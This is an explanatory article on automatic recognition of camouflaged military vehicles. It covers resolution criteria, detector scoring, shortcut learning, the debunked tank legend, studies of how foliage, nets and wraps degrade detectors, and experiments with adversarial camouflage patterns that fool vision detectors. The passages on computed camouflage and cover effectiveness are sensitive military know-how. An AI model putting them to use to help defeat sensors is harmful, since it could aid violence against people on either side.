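# Automatic recognition of camouflaged armoured vehicles and the limits of computer vision on the battlefield

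## What does it mean for a machine to recognise a tank?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects of military interest in sensor data and assigns them to classes, such as tank, truck or howitzer. The data may come from a video camera on a small drone, a thermal camera on an armoured vehicle or an imaging radar on an aircraft. Armies want the software mainly because it is fast. In *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, Ratches (2011) estimated that a person searching with the software's help needed about a tenth of the time a person needed alone. Ratches, a former chief scientist of the US Army's night-vision laboratory, also judged that people were still much better than algorithms at telling a target from its surroundings, and he counted camouflage among the reasons the technology had fallen short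 of what soldiers needed.

Crews make their vehicles harder to recognise by tying branches to them, stretching nets over them, wrapping them in heat-masking fabric and welding metal cages around them. Software trained on pictures of bare vehicles tends to do worse on covered ones, but how much this matters depends on the result the user needs. Detecting a warm shape under a tree is easier than recognising it as a tank, which is easier than identifying it as a T-90.

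*An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* (Dudgeon and Lacoss) traces part of the field to the early days of radar, when engineers worked out statistical rules for deciding whether an echo stood out from noise. Bhanu's 1986 survey, *Automatic Target Recognition*, which dealt mostly with thermal images, dated the first research to about 25 years earlier. Engineers of that period wrote every step by hand: a filter to sharpen the image, a rule to pick out bright spots, another to trace their outlines, and a classifier that compared measurements of each outline with stored examples. These systems did well on small test sets but produced many false alarms in practice, partly because real targets were often obscured. Radar systems had a similar structure. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) describes one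 that screened the image, discarded natural objects and classified the rest, and evaluates it on 339 targets and five square kilometres of background. Neural networks, which learn what to measure from labelled examples, were already one of several competing approaches in 1993, and have dominated work on camera images since the 2010s.

### Detection, recognition and identification

Detection means knowing that something of possible military interest is there. Recognition means knowing its general class, such as a tank rather than a truck. Identification means knowing the exact type, such as a T-90 rather than a T-72. Writers do not use these terms consistently, as Dudgeon and Lacoss warned, and some add a level called "classification" for telling tracked vehicles from wheeled ones.

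In 1958, John Johnson, who worked at a US Army laboratory at Fort Belvoir in Virginia, measured the resolution needed for each of these levels. *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991) describes his method. Trained observers viewed a target through an image intensifier, a device that amplifies faint light, at the distance where they could only just detect it. At the same distance, Johnson then showed them a pattern of light and dark bars with the same contrast as the target, and made the bars finer until the observers could barely separate them. The number of bar pairs (line pairs) that fitted across the target's smallest dimension was the resolution needed for detection. He repeated the procedure for the other levels and for nine targets, including three tanks, a jeep and a standing soldier. On average, the observers needed 1.0 line pair for detection, 1.4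 for judging which way the target was facing, 4.0 for recognition and 6.4 for identification.

Engineers now usually interpret these figures as the resolution at which half of all attempts succeed. Johnson and Walter Lawson stated this interpretation explicitly in a 1974 paper, which also lowered the figure for recognition from 4 line pairs to 3.

The criteria give a quick rule of thumb for any camera. At a distance of 1 kilometre, a camera with an image 640 pixels wide and a 30-degree field of view covers a strip about 536 metres wide, so each pixel covers about 0.84 metres. A tank 3.5 metres wide, seen from directly above, spans about 4 pixels. A line pair needs at least two pixels, one light and one dark, so the tank spans about 2 line pairs. That is enough to detect the tank but not to recognise it, even by the more lenient 1974 figure. Reversing the calculation gives the greatest distance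 at which this camera would satisfy each criterion.

| Level | Line pairs, average of nine targets (1958) | Line pairs, the three tanks (1958) | Line pairs, revised (1974) | Reach of the example camera, by the 1958 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 | about 2,090 m |
| Recognition | 4.0 | 3.3 to 3.5 | 3.0 | about 520 m |
| Identification | 6.4 | 6.0 to 7.0 | 6.4 | about 330 m |

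The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian drone maker who reported in May 2025 that the cameras on first-person-view drones, small craft that a pilot steers through the on-board camera, could not recognise targets 500 metres away.

Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015) observe in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* that people remember a simple version of the rule, four pixels on the target for detection, and forget its conditions. Johnson worked in a laboratory, with targets seen broadside, and he did not publish his raw data. The rule's most important omission here is clutter, meaning the bushes, rocks, buildings and other real objects that compete with the target for attention. Donohue reports later experiments by David Schmieder and colleagues in which a 50 percent chance of detection required 0.5 line pairs in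 low clutter, 1.0 in moderate clutter and 2.5 in high clutter. On those figures, an observer would almost certainly notice the tank in the example, at 2 line pairs, in an open field, but would find it only about 30 percent of the time in high clutter. Parking among bushes therefore helps hide a tank even without a camouflage net.

Johnson's numbers also describe people looking at a display. A neural network may need more or less information from an image than a trained observer does.

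### From image to label

A digital image reaches the software as a grid of brightness values. Most detectors first resize it to a fixed size, often 640 by 640 pixels, which can remove useful detail. Shrinking a frame from 1,920 pixels across to 640 turns a vehicle 12 pixels wide into one 4 pixels wide.

The first part of the network, called the backbone, then passes many small filters over the grid. Early filters respond to edges and spots. Later ones combine those responses into larger patterns, which for vehicles may correspond to a row of wheels, a turret or a barrel. Developers supply thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around each object and named it, and the training procedure adjusts the filters until the network's output comes close to the human labels. Because no programmer specifies the patterns, or features, the network learns whichever ones separate the classes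 in those images. If every tank in the training set had a visible turret, the network may depend on turrets.

A second part merges fine and coarse features so the network can detect both near and distant objects. A third part, the head, outputs boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1 for every class on the network's list. The widely used YOLO family ("You Only Look Once"), which dates from 2016, produces boxes and class scores in a single pass, fast enough for live video. Many YOLO versions output several overlapping boxes for one vehicle, and a clean-up step keeps the box with the highest score. The newer DETR family, built on the transformer architecture, does not need that step.

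A detector can assign objects only to the classes it was trained on, so it cannot report an armoured vehicle as an unfamiliar type. MS COCO, a civilian image collection that developers use to train many detectors, includes trucks and buses but no tanks. A detector trained only on those images can label a tank as a truck or miss it.

The software then discards every box whose confidence score falls below a set threshold and reports the rest. The network has learned to produce these scores, but a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90 percent chance of being right. Engineers use the term calibration for how closely the scores match the actual chances.

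Finally, in video, a tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next, so that the operator can follow one vehicle instead of receiving a separate report for each frame. When the vehicle passes behind a tree, the tracker can extrapolate its path and look for it on the far side. Bhanu described trackers of this kind in the 1980s and noted that one of them worked only if the vehicle did not change its velocity while out of sight.

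### Scoring a detector

Suppose that a test set of 100 images contains ten real tanks. The counts below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Reports | Correct | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real tanks that the software reports. At a threshold of 0.8, every report is correct but half the tanks go unreported. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 finds four of the five missing tanks but adds nine false alarms. No threshold in the table finds the tenth tank. All three rows use the same network, and the user chooses the threshold according to their tolerance for each kind of error.

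Average precision reduces such a table to one number by adding up the precision over the whole range of recall. With just these three rows, the first half of the range counts at precision 1.00, the next 0.3 at 0.80, the next 0.1 at 0.50, and the last 0.1, which the software never reaches, at zero. This gives 0.50 + 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.79, or 79 on a scale of 100. A real calculation uses every confidence score instead of three steps. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over classes. If trucks scored 61 in the same test, the mAP would be 70. A tank that the software labels as a truck counts as two errors, a miss for the tank class and a false alarm for the truck class.

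A report also has to be in the right place. Evaluators divide the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area the two cover together, and usually accept a report when this overlap is at least 0.5. A stricter score averages the results at ten overlap levels from 0.5 to 0.95, which can penalise a detector for errors no soldier would care about. If a tank seen from the side measures 9.5 metres with its gun and 7 metres without, a box that fits the hull perfectly but leaves out the barrel has an overlap of 0.74 and fails at the five strictest levels.

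*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The frames showed T-72s and other armoured vehicles, some partly hidden by trees. None of the networks had been trained on the military footage. The best reached an average precision of 29.3 at an overlap threshold of 0.5. For small objects seen from the air, those under 32 by 32 pixels, no model passed 10 on the stricter score. The tank in the camera example is far smaller still, at roughly 4 by 8 pixels. The test measured detection rather than recognition, because the evaluators merged all vehicles, civilian and military, into one class. These scores don't come from a purpose-built military system, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military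 images remains crucial. The scores do suggest that two line pairs, ample for a human observer in an open field, can be far too few for an off-the-shelf network.

Test scores are also a limited guide to battlefield performance because most of a battlefield is empty. Suppose the detector in the table, set at 0.5, processes 10,000 images containing the same ten tanks and keeps its rate of two false alarms per 100 images. It still finds eight tanks but produces about 200 false alarms, so its precision drops from 80 percent to about 4 percent. For this reason, military evaluators often plot the probability of detection against false alarms per square kilometre, or per square degree of view for sensors on the ground. Ratches calls false alarms the main obstacle to using the technology in ground combat. Operators who get too many switch the system off, and a crew that fires at a false target gives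 away its own position. He adds that a curve plotted this way holds only for one algorithm, one training set and one set of test scenes.

### Recognition, cueing and target lock

Press reports often use "AI targeting" for three arrangements that require very different things from the software. ATR, as defined above, finds and names objects. Ratches reserves the term ATR for systems that then act without a person's involvement, such as a missile in its final approach, but many writers use it for the software itself, regardless of who or what acts on the result.

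In aided target recognition (AiTR), the same software points objects out to a person, who decides what they are and what to do about them. An early example is SAIP, a system for radar images. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) reports that the software marked image areas that might contain targets, and human analysts then established the true type of each one. AiTR can be useful even when the software is poor at identifying objects, provided it detects them and does not overwhelm the analyst with false alarms.

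Target lock does not require recognition. A person chooses an object on the screen, and the software follows that patch of the image from frame to frame. It can follow any object that contrasts enough with the background, whether it is a tank or a haystack. Bhanu reported that earlier trackers often broke lock in heavy clutter and had great difficulty finding the target again.

The vocabulary of drone warfare blurs these differences. In its review of June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War applied the terms "machine vision" and "automatic image recognition" to target lock, in which drones store an image of a target and lock onto it, but added that these drones cannot distinguish targets independently. The same review covers Ukrainian software that helps find targets in drone video and passes them to strike units, which is closer to AiTR, and a Russian drone that reportedly selects and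 attacks targets without an operator's approval, which would be ATR in Ratches's strict sense. A cover over the vehicle affects the three differently. With target lock, a person recognises the target first, so a cage or net matters only if it prevents that person from picking out the vehicle or makes the tracker lose it.

### Kinds of cover

Cover here means anything a crew puts on or over a vehicle that changes how it looks to a sensor. Foliage, usually cut branches tied to the hull and turret, breaks up the outline and matches the surrounding vegetation until the leaves wilt. Netting, draped over the vehicle or stretched above it on poles, hides edges and softens the shadow. A multispectral wrap is a fitted material that reduces the vehicle's contrast in visible light, infrared and sometimes radar. A cage is a frame of bars or mesh that stands off from the armour to stop or set off attacking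 drones before they reach it, and it changes the silhouette as a side effect. A shed encloses most of the vehicle in metal plates, often leaving little more than the gun and the lower part of the tracks visible. Branches, nets and wraps mainly make the vehicle harder to detect. A shed hardly does this, since a large metal box crossing a field is easy to notice, but it hides the turret and hull shape that an observer or a network would use to work out the vehicle's class and type.

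## Why do covers make vehicles hard to identify?

A cover can hide the parts that distinguish one vehicle from another, break up the vehicle's outline, reduce its contrast with the background, or make it look unlike anything in the network's training images. Most covers do several of these at once, and each effect calls for a different remedy. Training on more images, such as tanks covered in leaves, can help a network cope with unfamiliar appearances, but it cannot recover features that are hidden from view, such as a gun barrel behind a tarpaulin.

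### Four effects of a cover

Partly covering a vehicle makes it hard to identify before it makes it hard to detect, because many armoured vehicles share the same basic plan of a hull on tracks, a turret and a long gun. A T-90 differs from a Leopard 2 mostly in details, such as the shape of the turret front or the number of large wheels inside each track (six on the T-90, seven on the Leopard 2). Branches over the turret and netting over the wheels hide those details, so the vehicle is still obviously a tank but its type is unclear.

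Covering a vehicle to break up its outline is like scribbling over a printed word. The letters are all still there, but extra lines cut across them. Neural networks are sensitive to this because they build larger patterns from short edges. A bare turret roof produces one long, straight edge. Under branches, the same roof produces dozens of short edges at every angle, most of them from twigs.

A net can make a vehicle hard to pick out even in full view by matching its brightness to the background. Suppose that grass has an average brightness of 120, on a scale from 0 to 255, and typically varies by about 15. A dark hull at 60 differs from the grass by four times that variation. A net that raises the vehicle's brightness to 110 reduces the difference to 10, which is less than the variation within the grass. The vehicle's edges become weak, and similar edges appear all over the field.

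Finally, a howitzer heaped with hay looks like a farm cart with a gun. A person who has never seen one can work out that somebody has put hay on a howitzer, but a network has only the associations it formed in training. If no training image combined tracks with straw, the training did not determine how the network should label the vehicle. It may still give the right label, or it may choose the class with the most similar features. Engineers call a systematic difference between training images and images in use a domain shift, and an image far from the training set "out of distribution". The tank sheds used in the war in Ukraine are an extreme case.

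Covers hide parts of a vehicle, break up its outline and lower contrast. This leaves less usable information in the picture, so human observers also find the vehicle harder to identify. A network can also have trouble because the covered vehicle looks unlike the images it was trained on, so the same photograph can be hard for one network and easy for another.

### Shortcut learning and the tank legend

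An unfamiliar appearance can badly disrupt a network's recognition of a vehicle, partly because of how the network learns. Training corrects the network's filters in proportion to the errors that remain. If turret shape alone identifies nearly every vehicle in the training set, the errors soon become small, and further training does little to strengthen the network's use of wheel spacing or hull length, even though those cues would also have worked. When branches cover the turret, the network then has no other reliable cue. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that works on the training images and others like them but fails elsewhere.

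Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning, and noted related problems in comparative psychology and education. Networks can rely on cues outside the object itself. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises research in which networks relied on backgrounds or textures, and so labelled the same object differently in different surroundings. It adds that the problem persists when the collected images share a bias, such as similar backgrounds. Classifiers of radar images can have the same weakness.

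Teachers and writers often use a story about tanks to show how a neural network can learn the wrong feature. In the version in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992), the army trained an early neural network to recognise tanks partly hidden behind trees. The network also succeeded on photographs held back from training, but it failed completely on new pictures taken in the same woods. Someone eventually noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows.

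This probably never happened. Dreyfus and Dreyfus introduced it as a "legend" and gave no source. The online essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of tellings, none of which leads back to an original report. They disagree on almost every detail, including the decade, the kind of photograph and the nationality of the tanks. In a widely read 2008 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the tanks were photographed on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny days. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, said in 2011 that the telltale difference came from how two rolls of film had been developed.

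The essay finds a plausible origin for the story. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in 2013 that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network trained to detect tanks. He suggested after the talk that it had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but he did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. The setting fits a real project from those years, in which Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A related report from 1962 describes removing overall brightness from the images, which would have made it hard for a network to rely on brightness as the story describes. The link between Fredkin's question and Kanal's project is the essay's conjecture, though a reasonable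 one. *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post on the same question, ruled out a much-reused set of tank images from 1993 as a possible source because the story was already in print by then. One public catalogue of AI failures still lists the story as an incident, although a report attached to that entry, the AI Incident Database's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011), is a partial copy of the essay that debunks it.

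Modern training practice makes this exact failure unlikely. Developers routinely brighten and darken training images at random, and they usually start from a network that has already learned edges and shapes from a large general collection of images. In 2017 Henderson and Rothe, who built a tool for inspecting image classifiers, blocked out parts of a picture of a tank. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reports that covering the sky made no difference to the network's answer, but covering the tank's tracks did. This was a demonstration on one network, but it points to the kind of shortcut that matters here, which is depending on a part of the tank that mud, tall grass or a hanging net can easily hide.

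Milder forms of the problem are well documented. The essay cites a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros, in which a classifier trained on cars from one public image collection was 57 percent accurate on that collection and 36 percent accurate on cars from another. The classifier was an older kind, not a neural network, but changing the collection alone lowered its accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though the cars had no covers.

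### What branches, nets and wraps cost a detector

The most direct measurement for military vehicles comes from Radboud University and TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works for the defence ministry. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) took GroundingDINO, a detector already trained on large general image collections, further trained it only on bare vehicles, and tested it on covered ones. They used 360 training images, 24 for each of 15 exact vehicle types, so the task was identification.

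For the test, the researchers gathered 303 photographs of covered vehicles from public websites. They could find suitable pictures for only seven of the 15 classes: three tanks (Leopard 2, M1A2 and T-90), two self-propelled howitzers (PzH 2000 and M109), an infantry fighting vehicle (CV90) and a light reconnaissance vehicle (Fennek). All except the Fennek have the same general layout of tracks, hull, turret and barrel. For comparison, they used 190 photographs of the same seven types without covers.

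The detector scored an mAP of 86.6 on uncovered vehicles and 56.8 on covered ones. Foliage lowered the score most, to 54.1, followed by netting, at 60.4. Multispectral wraps lowered it far less, to 75.4.

Stein and colleagues attribute the difference to shape. Branches and nets lie across the vehicle's edges and stick out beyond them, hiding parts of the vehicle and breaking up its outline. A wrap changes the colour and texture of the surface but follows the hull and turret closely, so the contours that the detector learned from bare vehicles mostly survive. This suggests that the detector relied more on shape than on paint. The test provides little evidence about the wraps' military value, because ordinary photographs do not show whether a wrap hides the vehicle's heat.

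The comparison between covers is less certain than the overall loss. There are only 69 wrap images, and they show four of the seven types, with no T-90, PzH 2000 or M109. If those four types are easier to identify even without covers, part of the wraps' apparent advantage comes from the selection of vehicles. The scoring may also overstate performance on wraps. Labelling a wrapped Leopard 2 as a T-90 would ordinarily count as two errors, but evaluators normally leave out classes with no images in the test set, so the false alarm for the T-90 isn't counted. The netting set has 141 images and the foliage set 93, or about 13 foliage images per type, so a few unusual photographs could shift a type's score considerably. Stein and colleagues repeated each training run three times and report the spread, but that measures chance variation in training, not variation due to which photographs were available.

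The photographs also determine which of the four effects the test can measure. Most are close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicle is large and easy to see despite its cover, but hard to identify. The 30-point loss is therefore mostly due to hidden parts, broken outlines and unfamiliarity, and has little to do with contrast. Some of the loss may come from badly placed boxes, which the results do not separate from wrong labels. The numbers come from one detector, and another could have different weaknesses.

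### Adding camouflage to the training images

One remedy is to train on covered vehicles, but photographs of them are scarce, and armies do not readily share the ones they have. Stein and colleagues made their own by using image-editing models, which follow written instructions, to alter photographs of bare vehicles. They asked for branches, hay or moss, several kinds of netting, and a multispectral wrap, while keeping the vehicle and the scene the same. The type of each vehicle was already known, so they could reuse its label for the edited copy. Software drew new boxes around the vehicles, and people corrected them.

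This produced 1,080 edited images. Mixing them with the real ones worked best when the edited images made up a quarter of the training material, so the detector was shown each real photograph nine times for every three edited versions. The researchers compared two editing models, Qwen and Flux, and a cruder method that drew parallel black bars at a random angle over 20 to 40 percent of the picture. The bars don't look like camouflage, but they force a network to cope with missing parts.

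| Training images | Uncovered | All covers | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare vehicles only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| A quarter with black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| A quarter edited by Flux | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| A quarter edited by Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| A quarter edited by Qwen after fine-tuning | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
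| Half edited by Qwen after fine-tuning | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

The best mixture raised the score on covered vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9 without lowering the score on bare ones. That recovers 13.1 of the 29.8 points lost, or about 44 percent. The test photographs were the same before and after, so they already contained the information needed for this gain, but the first detector had not learned to use it. Some of the remaining 17-point gap must come from parts that the cover hides, which no training can restore, and some probably comes from differences between edited and real camouflage, but the experiment cannot separate the two.

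Black bars raised the score by 5.8 points, to 62.6. They contain no leaves or netting, so this part of the gain comes from practice with incomplete vehicles. A detector that cannot always see the turret has to learn other cues, which directly counters shortcut learning. Qwen's images raised the score by a further 7.3 points, which suggests that a detector learns something more from realistic covers. Realism mattered most for foliage, where the edited images gained 20.1 points and the bars only 4.5. For netting, the bars achieved more than half of the gain, 8.1 points out of 14.4. One possible reason is that leaves add a lot of confusing texture, which a network must learn to ignore, while a net is more uniform. Training on bars and edited images together scored 69.9, the same as edited images alone, so the bars seem to add nothing that the edited images don't already provide.

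This division between occlusion and realism is rough, because the bars were spaced evenly across the whole picture, whereas the editing model put branches on the vehicle, where a crew would put them. Some of the gain credited to realism may therefore come from better placement. The edited images' advantage also depended on the share of artificial images in the training set. When that share was half, Qwen's edits scored 61.5 on covered vehicles overall and the bars scored 62.8. The edits still did better than the bars on foliage, but much worse on wraps.

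Training on edited images does not always help. Those made with Flux gave no more benefit than black bars. On inspection, Flux followed the instructions less faithfully than Qwen and preserved the vehicles' geometry less well. Training on Flux's images alone gave a score of 30.0 on covered vehicles and 28.4 on bare ones, far below the detector trained without camouflage. Stein and colleagues explain that the detector had learned a new shortcut, relying on flaws left by the editing that real photographs do not contain. Removing obviously faulty images, about a tenth of the total, made no meaningful difference.

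Adding Qwen's images generally improved recognition, but it lowered the score on wrapped vehicles from 75.4 to 70.9, although scores varied enough between training runs that the drop could be partly chance. Qwen had probably seen many pictures of branches and nets but few or none of multispectral wraps, and the wraps it drew looked unconvincing. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on 14 pairs of images, each made up of a real photograph of a wrapped vehicle and a copy from which Qwen had removed the wrap. The score on wraps then rose to 76.5, and to 79.8 when edited images made up half of the training material, but at that ratio the overall score for covered vehicles fell to 64.9. So the method needs some real photographs once a cover is unusual enough, but it may not need many. Stein and colleagues cite earlier work by Fokkinga and others, who improved a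 military detector after fine-tuning an image generator on as few as eight real photographs of each vehicle type.

The developer must also know which covers to ask for. This training prepared the detector for branches, nets and wraps, the same covers that appeared in the test. The test contained no cages or sheds, so it is unknown whether training with branches would help a detector recognise a tank inside a metal box.

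### Patterns computed against a detector

A crew can cover a vehicle with branches without knowing anything about the software used to detect it. Designers with access to a detector can also calculate which changes to a vehicle's surface would lower the detector's confidence most, and use them to make a pattern. Researchers call the result adversarial camouflage.

A pattern that hides a vehicle can be computed with the same mathematics used to train the network. Training calculates how a small change in each of the network's internal settings would affect the error, then adjusts the settings to reduce it. The same mathematics can keep the settings fixed and calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the score for "vehicle". Each pixel has very little influence, but a vehicle may cover thousands of them. Suppose that making each of 10,000 pixels slightly brighter or darker raises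 or lowers the score by 0.0001. Random speckle of that strength hardly matters, because about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, leaving a typical net effect of about 0.01. If every change lowers the score, the total effect is 1.0, a hundred times as much. Real detectors do more than add up the effects of pixels, but this is roughly why a computed pattern can have an effect out of proportion to its appearance.

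Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, attribute both detectors' vulnerability to computed patterns and their poor handling of domain shifts to shortcut learning. If a network depends on cues that people do not use, a pattern can destroy those cues without much changing how the object looks to a person. Even if the two problems share a cause, training on foliage would not necessarily protect a detector from computed patterns.

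Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, used an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs. The work was done at Carnegie Mellon University, Florida State University and the US Army Research Laboratory, which also funded it. The generator had to lower a detector's confidence while keeping each vehicle's structure and matching its appearance either to its immediate surroundings or to an object typical of the place, such as a tree for a car park. The photographs showed everyday vehicles, including cars, boats and aircraft, but no tanks. One set came from a general collection. The other showed cars in New Zealand from directly above at 12.5 centimetres per pixel, so a family car was about 36 pixels long.

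In these digital tests, the average precision of a detector called Faster R-CNN on the aerial photographs fell from 98.3 to 18.3 when cars took on the look of their surroundings, and to 27.5 when they took on the look of a typical object. A newer transformer-based detector, ViTDet, fell from 97.8 to 13.7 and 11.1. Results on the general photographs were similar, and across all the combinations the loss was between 69 and 87 points. (The "more than 38%" in the paper's summary refers to its margin over earlier methods.)

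Most of the drop in detection scores came from calculating the repainting to defeat the detector rather than from blending in. When Fang and colleagues repainted cars to match their immediate surroundings without that calculation, Faster R-CNN's aerial score fell only from 98.3 to 92.4, compared with 18.3 for the full method. Blending alone had a large effect in some cases. When cars were given the look of a typical object, ViTDet's score fell to 52.9, though the full method lowered it to 11.1. The repainting deliberately preserved the pattern of light and dark on each vehicle, which left much of its visible structure in place. That fits what Stein and colleagues found for wraps, though the two experiments used different vehicles and detectors.

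An army would seldom have a copy of its enemy's detector, but patterns computed against one detector also worked on others that had played no part in the design. Their scores fell by at least 47 points in every trial. The patterns also worked on general-purpose models that answer questions about images. On the aerial photographs, the share of correct answers about whether a vehicle was present fell from 96.3 percent to about 11 percent. Simple countermeasures helped only a little. Filtering the general photographs to remove noise raised Faster R-CNN's score from 15.0 to 29.8 in one test, still far below the normal 85.6.

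All of those results involve changing the pixels of a stored photograph, and the physical test was much smaller. Fang and colleagues projected 15 of the images onto 3D-printed models and photographed them in near darkness with a phone held close to the projector. The vehicles' confidence scores all fell below the chosen thresholds, which the paper reports as a success rate of 100 percent. But those thresholds were high, at 0.948 for the aerial scenes and 0.806 for the others. Some of the repainted vehicles may have scored as much as 0.5 to 0.7, so a user with a lower threshold could still have received a report. The test shows that such a pattern can survive projection and re-photographing, but not that paint or fabric would work on a full-sized, muddy vehicle seen in daylight from many directions.

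Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model three-dimensional shape, surface materials or changes of viewpoint. *VFACamou* (2026), which designs patterns for clothing, similarly criticises most studies for working with flat images when light, distance and angle all change as a drone moves. It computes the pattern over many simulated distances and poses so that the effect does not depend on one view. Each extra condition makes the problem harder, since a pattern that suits one angle may fail at another. For now, the digital results are strong evidence that detectors have this weakness but only weak evidence that a vehicle crew could exploit it.

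There is also little evidence about how these patterns affect human observers. Fang and colleagues asked people which of several repainted vehicles best matched its surroundings, and the team's own design was the most popular choice overall. They did not ask anyone to find the vehicle. A person may therefore easily see a car that the software misses, which matters if the software is used to select what the person looks at.

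### Small targets seen from the air

The balance between the four effects changes when a drone views the vehicle from a distance. If a tank covers about 4 by 8 pixels, the camera cannot resolve the wheels or the details of the turret, so hiding them with branches makes little difference, and contrast becomes the main concern. Of those 32 pixels, 20 lie along the border, where vehicle and background mix, compared with only 3 percent of the pixels in a close-up where the tank measures 100 by 200. A cover that blurs the edge therefore affects most of a small target but only a thin rim of a large one. The ranking that Stein and colleagues found, with foliage the worst and wraps the mildest, might not hold from the air. A wrap that matches the colour of the field could matter much more there because it reduces contrast, the only cue left. None of the work described here tested this.

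A separate branch of computer vision, camouflaged object detection, deals with objects that are hard to find. These are usually animals, and the software traces the outline of a hidden object without necessarily identifying it. *Synthetic-to-Real Camouflaged Object Detection* (Luo, Lin and Lin, 2025) lists the features that make this harder than ordinary detection: low contrast, blurred boundaries and a close resemblance between object and background. Some methods imitate a hunting animal by searching for a likely region first and then examining it. Others add an estimate of depth, partly to find smaller objects. All these methods still need the object to differ measurably from its background, and an object only a few pixels across may not do so in an ordinary colour image.

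Labelled images are scarce in this field too, because marking the outline in a single picture from one leading collection takes about an hour. Artificial images are an alternative, but Luo and colleagues found that models trained only on them did poorly on real photographs. Many of the artificial scenes were implausible, such as a rabbit against the sky. They therefore added real photographs without labels. The model predicts the outlines in those photographs, the system keeps the predictions that look reliable, and training continues with those predictions as labels. For the strongest of four models, this reduced the average error per pixel from 0.075 to 0.052, although a simpler, established method of using the unlabelled photographs reached 0.053.

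Armies collect large amounts of drone video that nobody has time to label, so a similar approach might suit them better than editing every possible cover into old photographs. But a model that confidently mistakes a bush for a covered vehicle can then train on that error.

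## What has happened on the battlefield in Ukraine?

For most of the war in Ukraine, people flew nearly all the drones, so crews changed the look of their vehicles to survive explosions or to hide from people. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions in 2024. That was equal to about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. At the time, a cover that confused only software would have done little for a Russian crew. By May 2026, some Russian units had painted white stripes on their trucks, apparently to confuse the software.

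| Change in appearance | Meant mainly to defeat | Evidence for that purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Branches and camouflage nets | Human eyes | Strong: armies did this long before recognition software existed |
| Logs, cages, metal rods and sheds | Warheads | Strong: the designs make little sense except as protection |
| Tyres on parked aircraft | Image-matching software | Moderate: a US official described the effect on software, not the Russian intention |
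| Striped trucks | Recognition software | Fairly strong, but it comes from bloggers and outside experts |

### Cages, sheds and nets

Early in the war, Russian drivers behind the front loaded their trucks with logs as makeshift armour (Newdick, 2026, *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*). Both sides later added cages, nets and rows of spikes. Some Russian crews built "turtle tanks", tanks covered by a shed of metal plates. *Тактика от 100 години*, Vesti.bg's Bulgarian summary of a report in the British newspaper The Telegraph, mentions two more devices: flexible metal rods that spread out like branches to keep a drone's explosion away from the armour, and spinning cables that knock drones out of the air.

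Neither account quotes a crew about its reasons, but a crew that wanted to hide a tank would almost certainly not put a corrugated metal shed on it. Nets are harder to interpret, since a loose net hides a vehicle and a taut one can also stop a drone. Newdick lists nets among the measures against drones, while CSIS describes both sides' camouflage as a way to deceive observers and algorithms. A photograph of a netted vehicle may not show which purpose the crew had in mind.

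The crew's purpose does not affect recognition. The 30-point loss that Stein and colleagues measured in the laboratory does not cover sheds. A shed might even make a vehicle easier for software to recognise once developers have enough pictures, because few other things on a battlefield are large metal boxes on tracks. A network could learn "turtle tank" as a separate class. It would then correctly classify the vehicle as armour but could not determine which tank was inside.

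### Tyres on bombers

In August 2023, satellite photographs showed Russian bombers parked with old tyres on their wings. The defence news site The War Zone suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that find their targets by image matching. Such a weapon compares its camera's view with a stored picture of the target and steers towards the best match. Dozens of dark tyres on a smooth wing make the match worse, much as branches on a turret roof do.

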